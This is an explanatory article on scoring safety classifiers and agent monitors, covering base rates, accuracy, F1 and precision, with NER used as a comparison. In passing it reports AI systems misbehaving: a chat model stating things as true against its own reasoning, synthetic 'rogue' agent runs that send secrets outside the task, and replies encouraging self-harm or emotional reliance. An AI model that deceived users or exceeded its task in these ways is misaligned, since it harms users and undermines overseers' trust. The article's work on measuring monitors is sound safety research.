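# Evaluating classifiers that flag rare harmful AI outputs: base rates, accuracy and span scoring

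## What did named entity recognition teach about measuring the detection of rare things?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public often also run a safety classifier, a second model that labels users' inputs or the system's outputs as harmful or harmless. Harmful material is rare, which makes it hard to measure how well the classifier detects it, because some of the obvious measures give high scores to a classifier that never flags anything.

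Researchers in natural language processing faced the problem of measuring the detection of rare things years ago in named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into kinds. They learned one lesson about accuracy and another about near-misses. Both seem as if they should apply to harmful text, but whether they do depends on how NER works and how people score it.

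### Finding names in text

A named entity is, roughly, anything that a proper name can refer to. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list people, organisations, locations and countries as the common kinds, and note that many projects also include dates and prices, which aren't really entities. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, describes a competition in which sixteen systems looked for names in English and German news. Its example sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad," contains an organisation (U.N.), a person (Ekeus) and a location (Baghdad).

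Software for this task first cuts the text into tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. The sentence about Ekeus has seven, counting the full stop. A tagger then labels each token. Three of the seven get a label for a kind of name, and the other four get "O", for "outside".

Many names run over more than one token, so the labels also have to show where a name starts and stops. In the usual scheme, the first token of a name gets a label beginning with B, any later token gets one beginning with I, and every token outside a name gets O. *Improving NER Research Workflows with SeqScore* (Lignos, Kruse and Rueda, 2023) gives the example "Alan Turing was", in which "Alan" is B-PER, "Turing" is I-PER and "was" is O. The two tokens of the name form a span, a continuous stretch of text with one label. With four kinds of name, the scheme has nine labels, a B and an I for each kind plus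 O. Most tokens in ordinary text are labelled O.

### Scoring a tagger

To score a tagger, researchers compare its output with a reference that people have labelled by hand. Leave aside the kinds of name for a moment and ask only whether a token belongs to a name. Each token then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Token belongs to a name | Token belongs to no name |
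|---|---|---|
| Tagger marks it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Tagger leaves it as "O" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

All the basic measures are ratios of these four counts. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 100 of which belong to names, and a tagger marks 90 tokens, 80 of them correctly. Then TP = 80, FP = 10, FN = 20 and TN = 890. The last column of the next table gives the scores of a second tagger that labels every token "O". N is the total number of tokens.

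| Measure | Formula | The tagger | "O" everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | (TP + FN) / N | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / N | 9% | 0% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 97% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 88.9% | undefined (0/0) |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 84.2% | 0% |

Precision is the share of marked tokens that belong to names, and recall is the share of name tokens that the tagger found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. A tagger with perfect precision and 1% recall has an F1 of about 2%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50.5%. True negatives count toward accuracy but not toward precision, recall or F1, and in this example they make up 890 of the 970 correct answers.

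This is how the tagger that marks nothing reaches 90% accuracy. It gets every "O" token right, so its accuracy is always 1 − π. The lesson for NER was that high accuracy alone is no evidence that a system can find names.

People often put the score of this trivial baseline at "above 90 percent". That figure holds for some collections of text and fails for others. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Sentence-Level Resampling for Named Entity Recognition*, counted the tokens inside names in seven collections (corpora, in the jargon), and the baseline's accuracy follows by subtraction:

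| Corpus | Kind of text | Tokens inside a name | Accuracy of "O" everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnEM | biomedical papers | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| WNUT | social media and other user text | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| OntoNotes | news, conversation, web | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| n2c2 ADE | clinical records | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| GMB subset | public-domain texts | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| CADEC | patients' posts about drugs | 15.8% | 84.2% |
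| CoNLL-2003 | news | 16.6% | 83.4% |

Among these corpora, a baseline that labels no tokens as names exceeds 90% accuracy only on AnEM and WNUT. On CoNLL-2003, arguably the best-known NER corpus, it scores 83%. The usual 90% figure holds up better in a wider sample. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) gives the share of name tokens in 22 data files, and the baseline would exceed 90% on fourteen of them. Its scores would range from about 82% on two of the CoNLL files to 99% on a set of Usenet posts, with a median of about 92%. It would score below 90% on most of the news files and above 90% on telephone conversations and web text.

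The two sets of counts disagree somewhat about the same corpora. For the CoNLL training data the 2017 figure is 14%, against 16.6% in Wang and Wang's table. The likely reason is that the 2017 counts leave out "miscellaneous" names such as nationalities and events: they show 20,038 names in the training file, and the organisers of the competition counted 20,061 people, places and organisations there, plus 3,438 miscellaneous names. Sapcı, Kemik and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on potential named entities during active label acquisition*, report a similar pattern, with 12% of tokens inside names in a corpus that marks diseases and chemicals and 8% in one that marks only diseases. So the base rate depends on what the annotators decided to look for as well as on the text. (It also depends on the unit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *ASTRAL*, give 11.6% for CoNLL-2003, but they divided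 the number of names by the number of tokens. Anyone who mistook that for the share of tokens inside names would put the baseline at 88%.)

Although nobody would deploy a tagger that marks nothing, training pulls real taggers in that direction. A tagger learns by reducing its total error over all tokens, and most tokens are "O", so it can do quite well by rarely marking a name. Wang and Wang describe the result as low recall with high precision. When they repeated the training sentences that were rich in names, particularly names of rare kinds, the F1 of BERT, a widely used language model, rose from 58.6 to 65.2 on the AnEM corpus.

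The 2017 comparison shows how widely accuracy and F1 can differ. On the Usenet posts, where a tagger that marks no entities is 99% accurate, the popular tagger Stanford NER had a recall of under 2% and an F1 of 2.9. Its training sample for these posts was deliberately small and the corpus has unusual rules for organisations, so the result shouldn't be used to judge the tagger in general. But an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have had trouble noticing the failure.

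### Why whole names, and why exact matches

Accuracy works tolerably for part-of-speech tagging, a related task that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, because every label is useful. Jurafsky and Martin report accuracies of about 97%, against 92% for giving each word its most frequent label. In NER most of the correct labels are "O", which marks words outside any name. Those words are not what researchers want to find, so they turned to precision, recall and F1. *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), a small comparison of older taggers with large language models, still reports accuracy but uses F1 as its main measure because names are a minority.

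Switching to F1 stops a tagger from scoring well by marking nothing, but it doesn't settle whether to count words or names. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) gives the example "Apple acquired the London office", where the reference marks "Apple" as an organisation and "London office" as a location. A tagger that marks "Apple" and only "London" has four of the five words right, but it has found only one of the two names. A program that used its output to look up the location would fetch the city instead of the office. Since NER is usually used to pass names to another program, it makes sense to count names. Scored that way, the tagger has one correct span, one wrong span and one missing span, so its precision, recall and F1 are each 50%.

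The two views can differ widely in practice. *From BERT to T5* (2026) reports 98.4% accuracy for BERT on validation data, but its error analysis includes a case where BERT marked "Washington" and left out "Metropolitan Club".

The CoNLL competitions made the whole-name view a rule. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder state that a predicted name counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and the best of the sixteen English systems reached an F1 of 88.8 under this rule. The competitions also supplied a common data format and a scoring script, which made results easy to compare and probably helped exact matching spread as much as any argument did. Some researchers promoted partial matching, but Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos (2021), in *Addressing Barriers to Reproducible Named Entity Recognition Evaluation*, found that exact-match F1 was still the most common measure in the field.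 Exact-match scores can still depend on the scoring program, because a tagger sometimes produces an impossible sequence of labels, such as the inside of a name with no beginning, and some programs repair these sequences while others discard them. Across the African-language data that Palen-Michel and colleagues tested, discarding them gave an F1 that was on average 0.61 points higher than repairing them, for identical output.

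Exact matching can penalise a tagger more for a partly correct span than for marking nothing. If the correct span is "London office", a tagger that marks only "London" incurs one error for the wrong span and another for the missing one, while a tagger that marks nothing incurs only the second. Chris Manning raised this objection in 2006, as Skeptric's *How not to Evaluate NER Systems* (2023) recounts.

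### What a safety classifier reads, and what follows a flag

Safety classifiers differ in how much of an exchange they take as input. The simplest filter only the user's request. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the classifier checks each medical question and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the language model. Others check the answer, or the question and answer together, which can matter when neither looks alarming by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a system with separate input and output classifiers against several that check the whole exchange. The production version has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a classifier that works on the model's internal activations and needs very little compute, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier of the exchange.

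A monitor is a classifier that watches an AI system's outputs or actions while the system is in use, and raises flags. When the system is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, the monitor needs more than text. The guardrail prompt in *OSGuard* (2026) supplies the user's original instruction, the agent's proposed actions, and a screenshot or structured description of the screen. The guardrail must then allow or block the plan. Reasons to block it include deleting files without a clear instruction to do so and sending data that the task doesn't call for.

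What makes a classifier good depends on what happens after the flag. There are four main possibilities, and systems often combine them.

The first is to block, so a false positive leaves the user with a refusal instead of an answer. In the medical benchmark, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two freely available classifiers, each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions. Llama Guard also blocked 64 harmless clinical questions, a false positive rate of 6.4%, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing which questions were harmless. Nobody has established that in advance for live traffic, so the refusal rates that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports from the first week of deployment are flag rates, which count rightful and wrongful refusals together.

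A flag can also send the case for review. The guard in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) can allow a request, warn, send it for review or refuse. For review, the user receives a fixed message with a request for context and a notice that a person may need to look at the case. A false positive here causes a delay and may take up a reviewer's time, so precision matters because that time is limited.

Redaction removes the harmful part and keeps the rest. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a research agent with guards at four stages, from the user's input to the final report. Each guard can refuse, redact and resume, repair the content, or let it pass. Redaction is the use that most resembles NER, because a program needs a passage's start and end points to cut it out.

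Finally, researchers may only want a count, such as the number of refusals or harmful answers. Individual labeling errors matter little for this purpose if they cancel out, but errors mostly in one direction make the count too high or too low. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort 4,065 responses into safety refusals, statements that there was too little information, and "other". The model returned nothing for 4% of the responses, which went into "other". A check by hand suggested that most of the "other" cases could have counted as refusals, so the count of refusals was probably too low.

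In all four uses the classifier, like a tagger, has to find a small minority of cases and can look accurate by flagging nothing. But the tasks differ in several ways. In the seven corpora of the table, names make up between one token in 26 and one in six, which is not very rare. A name usually has clear boundaries, while it may be hard to say which words make an answer harmful. And writers don't try to hide names from a tagger, whereas people who want harmful output have good reason to disguise it. Are the two tasks similar enough for the lessons about flagging nothing and about near-misses to carry over?

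## What does a classifier that never flags, or always flags, score?

The lesson about flagging nothing applies even more strongly to harmful text than to names, because harmful replies are much rarer than names in real traffic. But the test sets that researchers use to compare safety classifiers contain so many harmful cases that flagging everything often scores well.

### How rare harmful replies are

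OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Harmful replies are probably rarer than these sensitive messages, because ChatGPT may respond well to a person in distress, leaving a monitor for harmful replies with nothing to flag.

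Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the replies themselves. They had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the last reply in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026, all with the model GPT-5.4 Thinking. Three of their categories roughly match the topics of the 2025 estimates:

| Topic | Messages with signs of it (2025) | Harmful replies (2026) |
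|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 0.0037% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.01% | 0.0052% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 0.032% |

Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts are about 14 times as common as replies that give unsafe help with self-harm. For psychosis and mania the ratio is only two, and for emotional reliance there is no gap. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of figures come from different months, models and graders, and because a reply can encourage dependence when the user has shown no sign of it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.2, the rate of replies that encouraged emotional reliance was only 0.013%. Still, we can't assume that harmful replies are always a small fraction of sensitive conversations.

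Other kinds of harmful reply are more common. Williams and colleagues found hate in 0.039% of replies, harassment in 0.063% and disallowed sexual content in 0.11%. The rates for their eleven categories of disallowed content add up to 0.31%, which is an upper limit on the share of replies with any such content, because one reply can fall into several categories. Deception was about as common as all of these together, with GPT-5.4 presenting information as true against its own reasoning in 0.32% of replies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe failure rates that span four orders of magnitude across categories. Harm therefore has no single base rate, but 0.05%, or one case in 2,000, is a reasonable working figure for one category.

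These rates come from a classifier. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the total reported for self-harm (3.7 per 100,000). The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business customers, software that calls the model directly, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want harmful output might well be more common in some of those groups. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its forecasting method at about one case in 200,000 messages, so the method can't supply a base rate for rarer harms.

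A classifier that reads users' requests may face quite different rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Self-harm comes up in 0.05% of WildChat queries, the same share as OpenAI's estimate, but sexual content comes up in 5.9%.

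### Accuracy on real traffic

A classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 − π, where π is the base rate of harmful outputs. If the base rate is 0.05%, its accuracy is 99.95%.

Compare a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, figures that come from StepShield, a benchmark for monitors of AI agents. Its accuracy is the share of harmful cases times its recall, plus the share of harmless cases times the proportion it leaves alone:

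0.0005 × 0.954 + 0.9995 × 0.944 ≈ 0.944

In a million outputs, the two do as follows:

| | Never flag | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 0 | 477 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 500 | 23 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 0 | 55,972 |
| Accuracy | 99.95% | 94.40% |

At a base rate of 0.05%, the monitor finds 477 of the 500 harmful outputs, yet its accuracy is more than five points lower than that of a classifier that never flags. Accuracy would rank the two correctly if harmful outputs were as common as names in CoNLL-2003, a news corpus in which 16.6% of tokens belong to names. A tagger with the monitor's recall and false positive rate would have 94.6% accuracy on that corpus, against 83.4% for a tagger that marks nothing, though 83.4% still makes the useless tagger look better than it should.

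Compared with never flagging, each correct flag removes one error and each false flag adds one, so a monitor is more accurate only if its correct flags outnumber its false ones. For a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, this requires a base rate above about 5.5%. Five of the seven NER corpora exceed that. At a base rate of 0.05%, the monitor would need a false positive rate below 0.048% to beat never flagging, which is less than a hundredth of its actual rate.

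These scores don't settle whether the monitor is worth running, because accuracy counts a missed reply that encourages suicide and a needless flag on a recipe as one error each. Hardly anyone who runs a monitor would consider those errors equally bad. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about choosing language models to act as judges, advises against accuracy partly because a classifier can score high on heavily imbalanced data just by predicting the majority class.

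The usual replacement for accuracy is F1, as it was in NER. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Chinese, uses F1 with "unsafe" as the positive class on the grounds that accuracy can mislead on imbalanced safety data. A classifier that never flags has no true positives, so its F1 is zero at any base rate.

### F1 on enriched test sets

F1 has a weakness at the other end. Take a classifier that flags everything. Out of N cases it has πN true positives, (1 − π)N false positives and no false negatives. Put into the formula for F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), these give

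F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π)

On real traffic, with a base rate of 0.05%, "always flag" has an F1 of 0.001, which is too low to mislead. But the score rises with the share of harmful cases, to 0.67 when half are harmful and 0.95 when 90% are. No other rule that ignores the content does better. A classifier that flags a random fraction q of the cases has a precision equal to the base rate, π, and a recall of q. Its F1 is therefore 2πq / (π + q), which grows with q and is highest when every case is flagged (q = 1).

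Researchers enrich their test sets because, at a base rate of 0.05%, they would have to label about a million outputs to collect 500 harmful ones. They instead gather prompts or replies that are likely to be harmful, and the resulting test set can be very different from real use. For instance, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests consist of real prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that 21% of GPT-5.4's replies to the harassment prompts were unsafe, compared with 0.063% in production, a difference of more than 300 times.

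Several papers give the harmful share of common test sets. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, list six sets of replies in English. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a set of records of what AI agents did. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested Polish classifiers on PolyGuard-PL, a set of translated prompts. Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, combined harmful medical prompts with harmless ones. The last two columns of the table follow from the share alone:

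| Test set | Contents | Harmful share | Accuracy of "never flag" | F1 of "always flag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic, for comparison | replies | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.001 |
| WildGuardTest | replies | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0.29 |
| XSTest-Response | replies | 17.5% | 82.5% | 0.30 |
| PolyGuard-PL | prompts | 43.7% | 56.3% | 0.61 |
| Aegis 2.0 | replies | 48.5% | 51.5% | 0.65 |
| HarmBench | replies | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.67 |
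| R-Judge | agent records | 52.7% | 47.3% | 0.69 |
| SafeRLHF | replies | 55.2% | 44.8% | 0.71 |
| BeaverTails | replies | 57.4% | 42.6% | 0.73 |
| MultiTurnPSB | prompts | 82.3% | 17.7% | 0.90 |

An F1 of 0.70 is therefore well above the always-flag score on WildGuardTest and below it on BeaverTails. Newer collections can have the same problem. GuardZoo, which *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) assembles from nine earlier datasets, has 32,460 samples balanced between safe and unsafe. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses the prompts from HarmBench, which are all unsafe, so always flagging gets a perfect score there on every measure that can be calculated. Always flagging also gets perfect recall on any test set, and *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 classifiers, calls recall the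 critical metric for safety.

The share of unsafe replies depends on the model that wrote them as well as on the prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deliberately hard test on mental health in which 72.7% of replies from the August version of ChatGPT's default model were unsafe, against 7.4% from the October version. A classifier that always flags would score an F1 of 0.84 on the August replies and 0.14 on the October replies, even though the prompts were the same.

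### Real classifiers below the trivial score

Wang and colleagues asked 21 language models to judge the 571 records in R-Judge. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The scores just above the line are no easier to interpret, because a cautious judge and one that calls nearly everything unsafe can get practically the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records, the fewest of any model, but it missed many unsafe ones and got an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 96% of the safe records, and its F1 works out at about 0.70 from the other figures that Wang and colleagues give for it.

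Flagging every prompt in PolyGuard-PL gives an F1 of 0.608. Górski and colleagues report a lower F1 for their own classifier, Baszta (0.562), and for its rival Bielik Guard (0.475). Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.766) and HerBERT-PL-Guard (0.816) score higher than always flagging. Baszta does have some ability to detect harm, since it flagged about 57% of the harmful prompts and 36% of the harmless ones. The labels in this translated set are also noisy. But when 44% of the cases are harmful, F1 penalises false flags so lightly that flagging everything scores higher than a weak classifier.

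Their other main test set, Gadzi Język, is more lopsided, with 505 of its 520 Polish prompts labelled as crime. For each prompt, a classifier must decide on five categories of harm. Górski and colleagues noticed that a classifier that always flags crime and nothing else gets an F1 of 0.910 when all the decisions are pooled. Baszta got 0.929 and Bielik Guard 0.903. They printed the trivial score in the same table as the others and told readers not to treat the pooled figure as evidence of competence.

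On the crime category alone, a classifier that always flags has an F1 of 0.985, and three earlier versions of Baszta have exactly the same score. For one of them, Górski and colleagues present the rise from 0.675 to 0.985 as a success for their synthetic training data. The training data may well have helped, but we can't tell from the score, because they chose the flagging threshold that gave the best F1 on this very set, and almost any classifier could have reached 0.985 with a low enough threshold.

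Choosing a threshold this way can turn a working classifier into one that always flags. When Górski and colleagues set Baszta's thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, the threshold for crime fell to 0.025, and the classifier flagged every safe text they gave it. After they reset the thresholds on data that included safe text, it flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but its average F1 over the five categories of Gadzi Język fell from 0.700 to 0.496. The mix of cases in the training data can have a similar, milder effect. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for Taiwan trained on data that kept its natural share of unsafe cases, 7.2%. This classifier had higher precision, fewer false positives and slightly lower recall than a version trained on balanced data.

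### The two 82.3% figures in MultiTurnPSB

MultiTurnPSB shows how easy it is to pick the wrong baseline. To test classifiers, Sheoran and Hao used 464 harmful prompts from patients and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. A classifier that always flags would be right on 464 of the 564 prompts, or 82.3%. The paper reports the same accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini as a classifier, which makes it look as if the model had learned nothing.

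The match is a coincidence. The 82.3% is the classifier's accuracy at choosing among six labels, five kinds of medical harm and "benign". It happened to get 464 labels right, the same number as there are harmful prompts. The fair baseline for that task is to give every prompt the most common label, "benign", which scores 17.7%.

For the question of harmful or harmless, the accuracy follows from the misses and false alarms that Sheoran and Hao report:

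| | Harmful prompts flagged (of 464) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 100) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 17.7% | 0 |
| Always flag | 464 | 100 | 82.3% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 439 | 45 | 87.6% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet | 460 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.98 |

So GPT-4.1-mini does beat "always flag", by five points of accuracy and less than three of F1, even though it flags almost half of the harmless prompts. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.05%, its accuracy would be 55% and Claude Sonnet's 84%, both far below the 99.95% for never flagging. (Ordinary questions would probably set off fewer false alarms than XSTest's do.)

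Sheoran and Hao also tried the classifier as a defence. An attacking model pressed GPT-4.1-mini for four turns, and whenever the classifier detected harm, the system put a warning naming the kind of harm before the user's message. Unsafe replies at the fourth turn fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. By then the classifier chose the right label only 48.5% of the time, but nearly all its errors were confusions between kinds of harm, and it missed just 1.5% of the cases. This is good evidence that warnings help, but weaker evidence for the classifier, because every conversation started from a harmful prompt. A system that put a general warning before every message might have done as well, and the experiment had no harmless conversations to show the downside of unnecessary warnings.

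### Printing both baselines

An evaluation should print, beside every score, the harmful share of the test set (π) and what "never flag" and "always flag" would score on it. These baselines can be calculated from π without running anything. For accuracy they are 1 − π and π, for F1 they are 0 and 2π / (1 + π), and for recall they are 0 and 1. The baselines must be for the same task as the score. If the task has several categories, the baseline is the best constant answer, such as "benign" in MultiTurnPSB or "crime" in Gadzi Język. If a paper averages scores over several test sets, it should average the baselines too. Lenin and colleagues report an average F1 of 83.6 out of 100 over their six sets, and "always flag" would average about 56.

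A classifier can beat both baselines while mostly ignoring the reply it is supposed to judge. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had an average F1 of 72.8, well above the always-flag baseline of 56. Lenin and colleagues then tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It labeled both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs, because it had mostly been judging the prompt. "Never flag" and "always flag" get no pairs right on this test, since each gives both replies the same label.

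## If a monitor raises a flag, how likely is it to be right?

When the base rate is 0.05%, the monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate flags about 56,450 of every million outputs. Only 477 of those are harmful, so the monitor's precision, the share of flags that are right, is 0.8%, or about one in 118. Precision is this low even though the monitor judges about 95% of harmful outputs and 94% of harmless ones correctly, because there are 1,999 harmless outputs for every harmful one, and 5.6% of 1,999 is about 112 false flags.

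Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy to ignore this and expect about 95% of the flags to be right. The expectation is true on a test set that is half harmful, which may be why the mistake comes so easily. The table shows the same monitor at four base rates:

| Base rate | Right flags per million outputs | False flags per million outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 477,000 | 28,000 | 94.5% |
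| 8.1% | 77,274 | 51,464 | 60.0% |
| 1% | 9,540 | 55,440 | 14.7% |
| 0.05% | 477 | 55,972 | 0.8% |

### The formula

The share of all outputs that the monitor rightly flags is the base rate times recall. The share that it wrongly flags is the harmless share times the false positive rate. Precision is the right flags divided by all the flags:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

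This is Bayes' rule, which is simpler in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. For this monitor, that ratio is about 17, so at a base rate of 0.05%, a flag raises the odds from 1:1,999 to about 17:1,999.

Half of the flags are right when true and false flags are equally common. When harms are rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so this happens when **the false positive rate is about recall times the base rate**. At a base rate of 0.05%, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.048% for half of its flags to be right, the same threshold as for beating "never flag" on accuracy. For nine in ten flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be nine times lower, or about one false flag per 19,000 harmless outputs.

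Better recall would hardly improve the monitor's precision. Catching every harmful output would raise it only from 0.84% to 0.89%, whereas halving the false positive rate would almost double it.

The formula is certain, but applying it to a new base rate assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked it on financial data. Their detector looks for sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures and treats each as a sign of an official announcement, such as an inflation figure. Official calendars show which detections were correct. All detections around the Federal Reserve's scheduled announcements were correct, as were 91% of those on the first Fridays of the month, when US job figures usually come out. Precision was 18.3% on a wider set of business days, of which only 10.5% had an announcement.

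Averaging the precision from the first two sets of days would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the wider set. The formula predicted 17.7%, but Huang and colleagues calculated that using the detector's actual recall on the wider set, which was about 66%. With the 90% recall from the Federal Reserve's days, the formula would have predicted about 23%, which is still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5%.

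### StepShield at two base rates

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) mainly measured how early a monitor flags, but also how often its flags are right. They had language models write out runs of agents that write and run code. In the "rogue" runs, the agent at some point does something outside its task, such as sending secrets to an outside address. They tested several monitors on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. One was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt, which is the monitor in the examples so far. Another was a guard that searches for 847 fixed text patterns. They also tried other models as the judge, including OpenAI's o4-mini.

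| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.9% | 90% | 4.7% |
| Pattern guard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 0.06% |

Felicia and colleagues report precision of about 60% for the GPT-4.1-mini judge and 8.9% for the pattern guard at a base rate of 8.1%. The other precisions are calculated from the formula. The pattern guard has a recall of 86%, but its flags are almost worthless because picking runs at random would give a precision of 8.1%.

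The 8.1% base rate is the share of rogue runs in a larger test collection (639 of 7,935). Felicia and colleagues consider it conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% or more. But they also say they generated their runs partly because real rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation, which suggests a much lower rate in practice. The 0.05% in the table is the working figure for harmful chat replies, not coding agents, but it shows how far precision could fall.

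The false positive rates are also uncertain. The judge's rate of 5.6% comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so the judge's precision at a base rate of 8.1% could be anywhere from 42% to 77%. There was only one false alarm for o4-mini, so its precision at a base rate of 0.05% could be anywhere from 0.9% to 21%. To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.048%, an evaluator would need over 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

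The choice of clean runs may matter even more. On another set, whose clean runs came from the templates the team had used to develop the patterns, the GPT-4.1-mini judge had a recall of 62% and a false positive rate of 36.4%, which would give it a precision of 13% at a base rate of 8.1%. The pattern guard wrongly flagged fewer of those clean runs, 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues regard the 108 runs as the fairer test because they come from new templates. Still, neither set consists of real agent runs, and a monitor's false positive rate depends on the harmless cases used to test it.

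### How many monitors are informative at 8%?

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors on a harder task. A monitor reads the acceptable-looking early steps of a plan and must predict whether the plan will end in something unethical. In one example, a professor introduces a common grading guide and takes control of the final check on all grades. The hidden next step is to raise the marks of selected students.

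The paper illustrates the base-rate fallacy with 100 user queries, eight of them malicious. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of each kind flags about seven malicious queries and nine harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are right. The paper therefore reports "Precision@π", the formula above with π set to 8%. This base rate comes from studies of what users ask chatbots and, according to a footnote, isn't the rate at which models misbehave.

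The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate. None of the seven models in its main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9% of the unethical plans, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 30.8% of the unethical plans. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came closest, with a precision of 89% and a miss rate of 26.8%. On academic plans alone, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and the Qwen model did meet both conditions. The last two also met them on legal plans, although GPT-5-mini had written the plans.

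The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and the Qwen model failed by less than two percentage points. The base rate matters much more. If it were 0.05% instead of 8%, with the same error rates, fewer than 5% of the Qwen model's flags would be right.

Precision at a low base rate also shows which monitors are worse than their F1 suggests. Half of the plans in PreAct-Bench are unethical, so a monitor that flags every plan gets an F1 of 0.667. Gemma3-4B flagged every plan in three of the five subject areas, and its average F1 is exactly 0.667. The larger gpt-oss-120B scores only 0.455. But at the 8% base rate, 90% of gpt-oss-120B's flags would be right, compared with 8% of Gemma3-4B's in those three areas, where its flags carry no information. gpt-oss-120B's weakness is that it misses 62% of the unethical plans.

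*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes a similar measure for defences against deepfake fraud, with the assumed base rate stated next to the precision.

### Polish classifiers on real prompts

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, measured precision directly. They took 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models and ran several safety classifiers on them. Annotators then read every prompt that at least one classifier had flagged. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

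| Classifier | Flags | Right | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |

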